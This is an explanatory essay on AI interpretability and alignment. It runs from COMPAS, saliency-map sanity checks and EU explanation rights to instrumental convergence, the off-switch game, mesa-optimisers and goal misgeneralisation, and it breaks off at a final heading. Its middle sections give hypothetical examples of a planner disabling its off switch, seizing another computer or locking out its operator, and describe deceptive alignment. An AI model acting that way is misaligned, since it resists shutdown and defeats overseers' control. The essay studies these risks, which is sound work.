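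A simple formula that matches COMPAS is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but it does not reveal how COMPAS works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and that it may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Race could have improved ProPublica's predictions because the linear model fitted the effect of age poorly. Even if COMPAS does not use race to compute its scores, those scores could still have unequal effects on black and white defendants. Equivant could settle whether the formula uses race by publishing it.

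### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can read instead of trying to explain unreadable ones afterwards. Many explanation methods fit a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so if the original is still needed, the imitation must be wrong somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, the imitation misdescribes one decision in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether theirs is the one. An imitation can also predict the output well while relying on different inputs, as ProPublica's model shows.

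This argument is strong against imitations of a model but weaker against partial explanations of it. It can be true that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had owed $1,000 less, even though that statement leaves out nearly everything else about the model. Rudin objects that such statements are of limited use in serious decisions because the smallest change that would alter the decision can differ from one person to another, but this does not make them inaccurate.

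Her case also depends on the claim that readable models are as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so. The opposite view was common, and *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes researchers who thought that rule systems, decision trees and linear models usually predicted less well than neural networks. Rudin calls this trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth for structured data, meaning records with meaningful columns such as age or number of arrests. In her work on failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm would have.

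For recidivism she presents a model with three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. If no rule applies, it predicts no arrest. The 22-year-old with two priors meets the second condition. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model's rates of correct and mistaken predictions were similar to those of COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising

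share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ set to 0.01, CORELS keeps an extra rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The resulting list looks simple enough for a person to have jotted down, but CORELS can prove that no other list of rules scores better on its combined measure of error and length.

*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) supports the claim by showing that several standard methods were equally accurate across a wide range of recidivism problems. But CART and C5.0, two older algorithms designed for readability, did not reliably produce models that were both accurate and readable, so the study used a newer method to build short scoring rules. Good readable models exist for this problem, but, as Rudin acknowledges, finding them takes more computation and expertise than training a black box (a model that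 people cannot read).

She proposes that regulators forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

The main reply is that open-ended language tasks have no such alternative. A scoring rule can sort emails into spam and not spam by adding points for certain words. Nobody has a scoring rule or a list of rules that can reply to any email, summarise a contract or find a fault in a program as well as a language model can. The inputs to these tasks don't come as a short set of meaningful columns, and the possible outputs are practically unlimited. Rudin limits her accuracy claim mainly to structured data, although she argues that developers can build some readability into image models without losing accuracy. Her proposed ban would also permit a language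 model wherever no readable model performs as well.

The argument still applies when an organisation uses a language model for a narrow decision. A lender might ask a model to approve or refuse loans based on applicants' letters. The lender could instead have the model extract the income and debts from each letter, then apply a published scoring rule. The extraction would remain opaque, but an applicant could check the extracted figures and the score calculation.

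### Saliency maps and their sanity checks

Researchers have developed methods to explain individual outputs of models that nobody can replace with readable ones. Saliency maps are among the best known. For an image classifier, the simplest kind measures how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the score for a label such as "dog", and shows the result as a heat map over the picture. If the dog's face lights up, the score is sensitive to those pixels, which does not necessarily mean that the network recognised the face.

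*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. The paper illustrates this with the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for which the map is the pair of weights. If the weights are 3 and 0.5, the map highlights the first input. Replacing them with random values such as 0.2 and 1.4 should make the map highlight the second input instead, and if the map stays the same, it cannot be explaining the weights.

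They applied this test to full networks by replacing the learned weights with random ones in all layers at once, in progressively more layers, or in only one layer at a time. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise arbitrary answers, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. They judged similarity by eye and with numerical measures, such as the correlation between pixel rankings.

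Several methods for mapping which parts of an input influenced a network's output failed tests of whether their maps reflect what the network learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's parameters or its training data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. For a picture of a handwritten zero, most methods produced similar maps for a network trained on random labels and a network that had learned to read digits. Some of the numerical measures distinguished the two cases, but a person looking at the maps would have missed the difference.

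The failed maps had looked convincing because they outlined objects, and people expect a good explanation to pick out the object. An ordinary edge detector also outlines objects, without having learned anything about dogs or digits. Rudin gives a related example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly identical on the same photograph of a dog. A map can show which parts of an image affect the network's output without showing how the network uses them.

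*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. If each picture contains one bright object on an empty background, almost any method will highlight the object, even for a random network. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. Its earlier failure therefore does not prove that its maps are always useless. The researchers also point out that, in general, nobody knows what the correct map is.

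Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image model designed to show how much each image patch contributes to the output. Its maps of these contributions changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights, which they took as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The test can show that a map depends on the weights, but such a map can still be misleading.

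Saliency methods also show that developers can run a safety method without being able to rely on its result. These methods produce a plausible-looking map for almost any network, including one with random weights.

### Disclosure, audits and the right to explanation

Disclosure can remedy secrecy, and training can help people who lack technical knowledge, but neither gives meaning to the numbers inside a deep network. Both work for simpler systems. If Equivant published COMPAS, defence lawyers could check the arithmetic and researchers could settle whether race enters the formula. A judge can learn to read a scoring rule in an afternoon.

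A source-code audit is even less informative about the behaviour of a neural network, because what the network has learned is in its weights. The code specifies how to multiply and add those weights. With different weights, the same code can run a model that gives good medical advice or one that gives dangerous advice.

| System | Main source of opacity | What full publication would provide | What would remain unexplained |
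|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Lack of training | The rules and the chain behind each conclusion | Why the authors chose those rules |
| COMPAS | Secrecy | A formula that an expert could read | Why the designers chose those questions and weightings |
| Deep network | Mismatch with human reasoning | Every weight, and the ability to rerun the system | What the intermediate numbers represent |

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those used in employment,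 education and access to essential services such as credit.

This right already applies on paper, but it may have little effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A week earlier, an amending EU regulation had postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amendments do not change Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that obligations they do not address keep their original dates.

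Two other provisions weaken the right for now. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, but it has been postponed. A lender might therefore have to give an applicant an explanation 16 months before the developer has to supply the information the lender needs. Under Article 111, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces it, the Act generally applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could exempt an unchanged credit-scoring system indefinitely, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A person refused a loan in October 2026 would therefore be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

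The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, separately covers fully automated decisions. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated credit assessment can demand an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, because disclosing a formula does not mean people can understand it. However, the ruling cannot provide an account of a deep network where none exists.

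Article 86 may require less than that. A lender could explain that a network scored the applicant on income, debts and payment history, and that the lender refuses everyone below a certain score. This describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining why the network scored this applicant so low. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documents that accompany the output of explanation methods and could help organisations meet both articles. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which takes credit scoring as its example, argues that the law should seek justifiable decisions rather than explainable systems. A lender may be able to justify a refusal, for instance because the applicant's debts exceeded a published limit, without knowing what happened inside the network. But that justification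 may be unrelated to the actual cause of the refusal, as with the bank whose algorithm used addresses in place of race.

### Rerunning and altering a network

A deep network is in one respect easier to study than a secret system, because anyone who has its weights can run it as often as they like, change one input at a time, switch off a unit or replace a whole layer, and observe the effect on the output. The sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues depended on this access. Nobody outside Equivant can randomise part of COMPAS to test whether an explanation reflects how it works, and a defendant sees only the scores for one set of answers.

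An investigator could rerun the network with the 22-year-old's age set to 23, 24, 25 and so on, keeping everything else fixed, to find the age at which his predicted risk falls below the official's limit. Researchers can also use probing and steering methods, and developers can read the text that some language models write before answering. MYCIN's designers needed none of this to find out which rules the program had used, because they could read the chain of rules. With a network, investigators have to run experiments instead, and each experiment shows only what happens under the conditions tested.

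This advantage depends on access to the weights. When a company offers a model only through a website, outsiders can change the input but cannot inspect or alter the network itself, so secrecy limits them much as it does with COMPAS. Altering a network can also put it into a state that never arises in normal use, and the effect may reveal little about how the network usually works.

The number of possible inputs also limits what an investigator can test. Trying every combination of answers to the five-item scoring rule would take a few minutes, but a language model with a vocabulary of 155,136 tokens has about 10^519 possible prompts of 100 tokens. The man who wants to know whether his age decided his case needs only a few runs, but a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour also has to consider prompts nobody has thought to try.

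## What did the argument about utility-maximising AI assume about the machine?

Nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt, so some researchers have tried to predict the behaviour of advanced AI from general principles of rational choice. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, noted that such predictions may be possible even for a machine too complex for people to analyse. The best-known argument of this kind concludes that a sufficiently capable AI would resist being switched off and would gather resources, almost whatever its goal. It has five steps:

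1. An agent whose preferences break certain rules of consistency can lose things it values and get nothing in return.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will avoid such losses.
3. Its choices will therefore maximise the expected value of some utility function, which is a numerical ranking of outcomes.
4. With almost any utility function, an agent does better if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and gains resources.
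5. A powerful agent that does these things may harm people who want to switch it off, change it or use the same resources.

Researchers call the first three steps the coherence argument.

### Expected utility and the four axioms

The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula

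EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum covers every outcome o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent takes action A, and U(o) is the utility of o. Suppose a delivery robot can take the motorway, with a 90% chance of arriving on time (utility 10) and a 10% chance of losing the parcel in an accident (utility 0). The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If a back road always gets it there late (utility 8), a robot that maximises expected utility takes the motorway.

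In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that four rules, or axioms, are enough to guarantee that an agent's choices fit this formula. The axioms concern lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), lists them:

- **Completeness:** for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
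- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it still does when someone mixes both with the same third lottery. For any probability p between 0 and 1, it strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.
- **Continuity:** if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

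An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. Only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

An observer can work out the utilities from the agent's choices. The observer gives on-time delivery a utility of 1 and a lost parcel a utility of 0, then offers the robot a choice between guaranteed late delivery and a gamble that delivers on time with probability p and otherwise loses the parcel. If the robot is indifferent when p is 0.8, late delivery has a utility of 0.8. These numbers summarise the robot's choices, but the robot need not contain them or calculate with them. Arbital's *Expected utility agent* warns that people easily confuse an agent they can view as a maximiser with one that has a maximiser's internal structure.

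### A money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a program manages a company's data storage with a budget of $1,000. It prefers Dublin to Oslo, Oslo to Madrid, and Madrid to Dublin, and will pay $10 to move the data to a site it prefers. The data starts in Dublin. A broker offers to move it to Madrid for $10, then to Oslo for $10, then to Dublin for $10, and the program accepts each offer. The data is now back where it started, and the budget is $970. After 33 such rounds, the data is in Dublin again and the budget is $10.

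A program with a consistent ranking, such as Dublin first, Oslo second and Madrid third, would have refused the first trade. The cycle in the example leads to a loss only if the broker knows about it and the program accepts each offer without looking ahead. Bostrom made a similar point about agents with inconsistent probabilities, who can lose money to a bookmaker who offers them a cleverly chosen set of bets. Agents who don't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or who refuse all bets, lose little by staying inconsistent and save the effort of correcting themselves.

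### Basic drives and instrumental convergence

The fourth step of the argument comes largely from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improving systems converge on a design based on von Neumann's economics. They would show four tendencies: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he extended the claim to sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". He called the tendencies drives because they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

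Bostrom restated the idea as two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about calculating digits of pi. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

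The argument does not require the machine to have an urge to survive. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for that reason, and compared these intermediate goals to filing a tax return, which people do because it helps them avoid trouble. A machine that does not value its own survival still has a reason to stay on if it can do more for its goal tomorrow. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because a later version with a different goal would not work towards the present one.

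An agent with a modest goal can still have an incentive to gather resources. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a small chance that it has miscounted or that one is faulty, so it can raise its expected utility slightly by checking again, and then again with better equipment. It stops only if checking itself reduces its utility or some other action has higher expected utility.

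Bostrom also gave exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises, or discard part of a complicated utility function that takes more resources to store than it is worth. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily acquire and use resources, or that faces equally powerful rivals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, described the earlier arguments as "primarily philosophical" and built a mathematical model of the incentive to acquire resources. The incentive exists only if those resources let the agent carry out a better strategy for its goal, which is plausible for many goals but not all.

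### A planner with a written objective

The argument applies most directly to a planner whose engineers have written its objective as a formula. Its utility function is in the code, so nobody has to infer one from its behaviour. The planner carries out whichever plan has the highest expected score.

Suppose the score is the number of digits of pi the planner calculates in the next 100 hours. It produces a million digits an hour, and its operator intends to switch it off after 10 hours. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 10 million digits. If it tries to disable the switch, it has a 90% chance of running for all 100 hours and a 10% chance that the operator notices and stops it immediately. The expected score is 0.9 × 100 million = 90 million, so the planner disables the switch. It can then spend five hours taking over a second, identical computer. If it calculates nothing during those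 hours and runs at double speed for the remaining 95, it produces 190 million digits instead of 100 million.

The result depends on details the engineers control. If the planner counts only digits from the next five hours, a shutdown after 10 hours does not affect its score. If its world model contains only arithmetic, it cannot represent the switch. An ordinary chess program is limited in the same way, since it searches over board positions and not over ways to stop its user from closing the window. And if disabling the switch is not among the actions the planner can take, it never evaluates that option.

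The engineers could also subtract 200 million points for disabling the switch. That would remove this plan, but the planner might instead lock the operator out of the room, which has the same effect and no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues documented the same difficulty in games and simulated robots.

### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed changing the objective. The machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he co-wrote, shows in a simple model why such a machine could benefit from leaving its off switch working.

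In the off-switch game, a robot can act without consulting the human, shut itself down, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting has a utility of U for the human, and shutting down has a utility of 0. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility, but it does not know U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this by having nature draw U at random. The human sees the result, while the robot knows only the probabilities.

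Suppose an office robot is deciding whether to delete a folder of old files. It assigns a 60% probability to its owner benefiting from the extra space (U = 10) and a 40% probability to the owner still needing the files (U = −10).

- If it deletes the folder, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- If it shuts down, the utility is 0.
- If it waits, the owner allows the deletion only when it would help, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

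The robot waits because the owner knows something it does not. In general, waiting for a fully rational human is worth the expected value of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as the robot can get by acting or shutting down without asking. But if the robot is certain that deletion would help, waiting and acting both give 10, and it has no positive reason to leave the switch working.

The robot's incentive to wait is weaker when the owner makes mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e points. This exceeds the 2 points from immediate deletion as long as e is below 40%. If the robot becomes 95% confident that the owner wants the files gone, immediate deletion is worth 9 points and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the robot waits only if the owner errs less than 5% of the time. As the robot learns more about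 what the owner wants, it has less reason to wait for an answer that might be wrong.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the human communicates preferences and the robot estimates them with a machine-learning model. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not always enough, however. At 95% confidence the office robot is still uncertain, but it bypasses an owner who errs 10% of the time.

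If there is also a 5-point penalty for interrupting the owner, the value of waiting in the original example falls from 6 to 1, and the robot deletes the folder. The designers must also give the robot reasonable initial beliefs. If they leave out the possibility that anyone needs old files, the robot will be wrongly confident that nobody does.

Within these limits, the proposal is a good answer for a planner, because engineers can write the probabilities into its code. It does not transfer directly to a network trained on text and feedback, because engineers can't write uncertainty about what people want into the network's code. Developers would have to train the network to have that uncertainty, then find out whether they had succeeded.

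### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Russell's proposal accepts that advanced AI will maximise something and changes what it maximises. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah instead questioned whether the coherence argument shows anything about behaviour. In 2018 Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gave a method for constructing a utility function that any agent maximises perfectly. Let h be the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let a be its next action. Then define

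U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns one point at every step by doing what it would have done anyway, and no other behaviour earns more. The storage program that paid $990 to return its data to Dublin is also a perfect maximiser by this definition, since it scored the maximum 99 points over its 99 trades. A lamp that blinks at random intervals is a perfect maximiser too, but it does nothing to protect its power supply.

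A planner whose written objective was to blink as often as possible might well protect its power supply, because it would search for ways to keep blinking. The random lamp does not search this way, and attaching a utility function to its behaviour afterwards does not help an observer predict what it will do.

The storage program looks irrational only if its utility function is defined over outcomes such as where the data is and how much money is left. That is a sensible way to judge a storage program, but it adds an assumption about the program's goals that is not in any of the four axioms. In a world without chance, the axioms require even less, because the ones about gambles don't apply and the rest essentially require only a consistent ranking.

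Shah rejected the claim that intelligence by itself implies goal-directed behaviour. He treated whether people are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate question, and did not conclude that advanced AI will be safe. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts that coherence is logically consistent with any history of behaviour.

### Thornley's objection to the theorems

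Thornley disputed the first step of the argument. Many writers had claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. He checked the theorems they cited and found none that proves this.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem links the four axioms to expected utility, but it is not about losses or exploitation. Neither is Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, nor the related Bolker-Jeffrey theorem. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper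 in which Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from an absence of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness.

Thornley argues that completeness can fail even though an agent always has to choose something. The example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. Suppose an agent prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of cash would make it prefer that pile. But the agent may still have no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent the preferences of an agent with even one such gap.

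A money pump can exploit such gaps. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap went against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley points out that its preferences did not force it to make both swaps, and proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. He proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

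The storage program is not protected in this way, because its strict preferences form a cycle. Thornley's objection therefore does not affect the simple argument against cycles, but it shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without having a utility function. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

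Some defenders reply that "coherence theorem" was always a looser label for results that link avoiding some kind of loss to some kind of consistency. On that reading, Thornley's title is too strong, but the gap he found in the argument remains. Separate results about beliefs, bets and preferences do not together prove that every advanced AI will maximise expected utility.

### Selection, competition and long tasks

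The best replies to both critics do not rely on a theorem. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that pressure towards coherence can still push AI towards goal-directedness. An agent that cares about its budget has a reason to change if it discovers that it has been paying to end up where it started. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

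Training could supply the missing assumption about outcomes. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent only if it finishes a program within 200 steps, and the task needs 150 useful steps. An agent that spends a third of its steps undoing and redoing work has only about 133 useful steps, so it fails. Training therefore favours agents that waste fewer steps. It's still logically possible for an agent to have a utility function that values going in circles, but an agent that acts on it would earn little reward.

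The pressure increases with the length of the task. If the task needs only 15 useful steps, the wasteful agent finishes within the limit and training does not correct the waste. Longer tasks also give an agent more opportunities to benefit from planning, recovering after an interruption and saving resources for later. These skills are useful for software engineering, and some would also help an agent that resisted shutdown.

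Competition works in a similar way. A firm that loses $990 to the broker by using the storage program will probably replace the program. Customers who want finished work will tend to buy agents that reliably bring about results, even if nobody sets out to build a utility maximiser. But many customers want a translation or a route, and a tool can provide either without pursuing its own goals in the world.

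These replies show that goal-directed behaviour is likely in agents trained on long tasks, but they do not establish every part of the original conclusion. Selection removes only the inconsistencies that reduce reward in the situations training covers. It also favours whatever behaviour the developer rewards, so interrupting the agent during training and rewarding it for stopping creates pressure against resisting shutdown. An agent might care only about completing its current task, which would give it little reason to survive afterwards. Finding out whether training instils lasting goals at all requires experiments.

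The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is true whatever the machine is made of. The other premises depend on the design, as the table sets out.

| Premise | Planner with a written objective | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The system cares about outcomes in the world | Engineers write the outcomes into the score | Depends on what training has produced |
| Its preferences are complete and consistent | A single numerical score ensures this if the search is accurate | Training favours consistency where inconsistency costs reward |
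| It looks far enough ahead for shutdown to matter | Engineers set the time horizon | Depends partly on the length of the training tasks |
| It can represent and affect its off switch | Depends on the world model and the permitted actions | Text can teach it about switches; its tools and permissions limit what it can do |
| More resources would help its goal | True of many objectives without a limit or a cost | True only if it has learned such a goal |
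| It has no reason to defer to people | True unless engineers build in uncertainty about what people want | Depends on training, because engineers cannot enter the uncertainty directly |

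## Do trained systems pursue goals in the way the argument expects?

A planner pursues the objective its engineers wrote into it. Engineers who train a network instead choose a reward, which only determines how training changes the network's weights. If the trained network has a goal at all, the goal is a by-product of those changes and may not be to obtain the reward.

### How a reward changes a network

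Consider a game-playing agent that can go left or right. Suppose it has a single weight w and goes right with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). At first w is 0, so p is 50%. The agent goes right, reaches a coin and earns a reward of 10. A common type of training algorithm, called a policy gradient method, then changes the weight by

Δw = learning rate × reward × (1 − p),

where the last factor measures how strongly w affects the probability of the action the agent took. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the agent now goes right 62% of the time.

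The training program used the reward of 10 only in its own calculations and never gave it to the network as an input, so the developer can delete the reward function after training and the agent will play exactly as before. All that remains of the reward is a weight of 0.5, and that weight does not show whether the agent was rewarded for going right, touching a coin or reaching a wall. If the three always coincided in training, each describes what the agent learned equally well.

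### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what it optimises for. People designed the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap does not look for ways to do so. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone can't settle whether a system does this, because anyone can invent an objective that a bottle cap maximises, as with Shah's blinking lamp.

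A training algorithm is an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights. It may find weights that make the network an optimiser too, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. The network then has its own objective, which may differ from the one used in training. In their example, an agent earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. The agent could earn full reward by seeking either doors or red objects, so in a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to either.

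A developer therefore faces two problems. The outer alignment problem is to choose a training objective that matches what people want, which OpenAI failed to do with its CoastRunners boat. The inner alignment problem is to get the network's own objective to match the training objective. A developer can solve the first and still fail at the second.

Hubinger and colleagues also asked when training would produce an optimiser at all. Training can give a network ready-made habits for particular situations or a general ability to search for a good action. In their simple model, the total optimisation available in each situation is

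(P − f(x)) / N + x,

where P is the training effort, N is the number of situations that need different strategies, x is the amount of search the network does for itself, and f(x) is the training effort needed to produce that ability. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 50x. With 10 situations, putting all the effort into habits gives 1,000 / 10 = 100 units for each, while putting it all into search gives only 1,000 / 50 = 20. With 200 situations, habits give 5 units and search still gives 20. Varied training therefore favours search, although Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's assumptions are questionable.

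A system's design also affects whether it can be an optimiser. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be one. A recurrent network has more room to search because it can pass intermediate results from one step to the next. By the same reasoning, a language model that works through a problem over thousands of tokens has more room to search than one that answers immediately.

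Hubinger and colleagues worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a network with a different objective from the intended one behaves well during training because doing so serves its own objective later. Good test results would then be weak evidence of safety. This was a theoretical argument in 2019. They thought that no system then was a dangerous mesa-optimiser, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one.

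### Turner's argument about reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, criticised the assumption that a very capable trained agent would primarily want reward. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In one example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and grasping it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but training has never strengthened any plan to press it. The robot also has a reason not to press it, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of cleaning up.

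The usual counterargument is that training selects agents for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people care mainly about that. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, such as a clean floor. This reply shows convincingly that agents need not end up wanting reward, but it does not rule out that some will.

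Turner agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that training a network on an objective does not install that objective in it, but they disagree about what developers should do next. Hubinger and colleagues treat the training objective as a specification that the network's own objective should match. Turner treats reward as a tool for strengthening some computations over others. He advises developers to stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise and to ask instead which computations each reward strengthens. On his view, two rewards with the same best strategy could produce different agents, because they strengthen different computations during training.

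Turner later limited the argument to policy gradient methods and similar algorithms. A planner that learns to predict reward, then searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, comes much closer to having reward as its target. He also had not analysed agents that start as language models, and he conceded that varied training could make a difference. If an agent is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, only the mazes strengthen its maze-solving habits, but both tasks could strengthen a habit of thinking about reward. Developers now train language-model agents on similarly varied tasks.

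The argument also doesn't rule out power-seeking. A robot that cares about clean floors, not reward, could still seize the button to stop anyone from retraining it, which would be instrumental convergence.

### The CoinRun experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any, so the reward matched exactly what the designers wanted. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places.

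The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. It had kept its skills after the change but was using them to go right. Further tests supported "move right" over "move to the wall" as a description of its goal. The researchers also examined the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training. They found that the critic and the part that chose the actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so even this small system had no single learned goal.

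In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was always useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. This resembles the resource-gathering that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but they expected an agent to gather resources because it had worked out that doing so would help. Here, training had made collecting keys a habit.

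More varied training largely fixed the CoinRun failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often during testing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different algorithm, which kept learning in the changed levels without reward information there.

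The researchers found these remedies easily because they had created the ambiguity themselves and knew which feature to vary. Developers of a language model, however, have no complete list of the features that happened to accompany high reward across thousands of tasks.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

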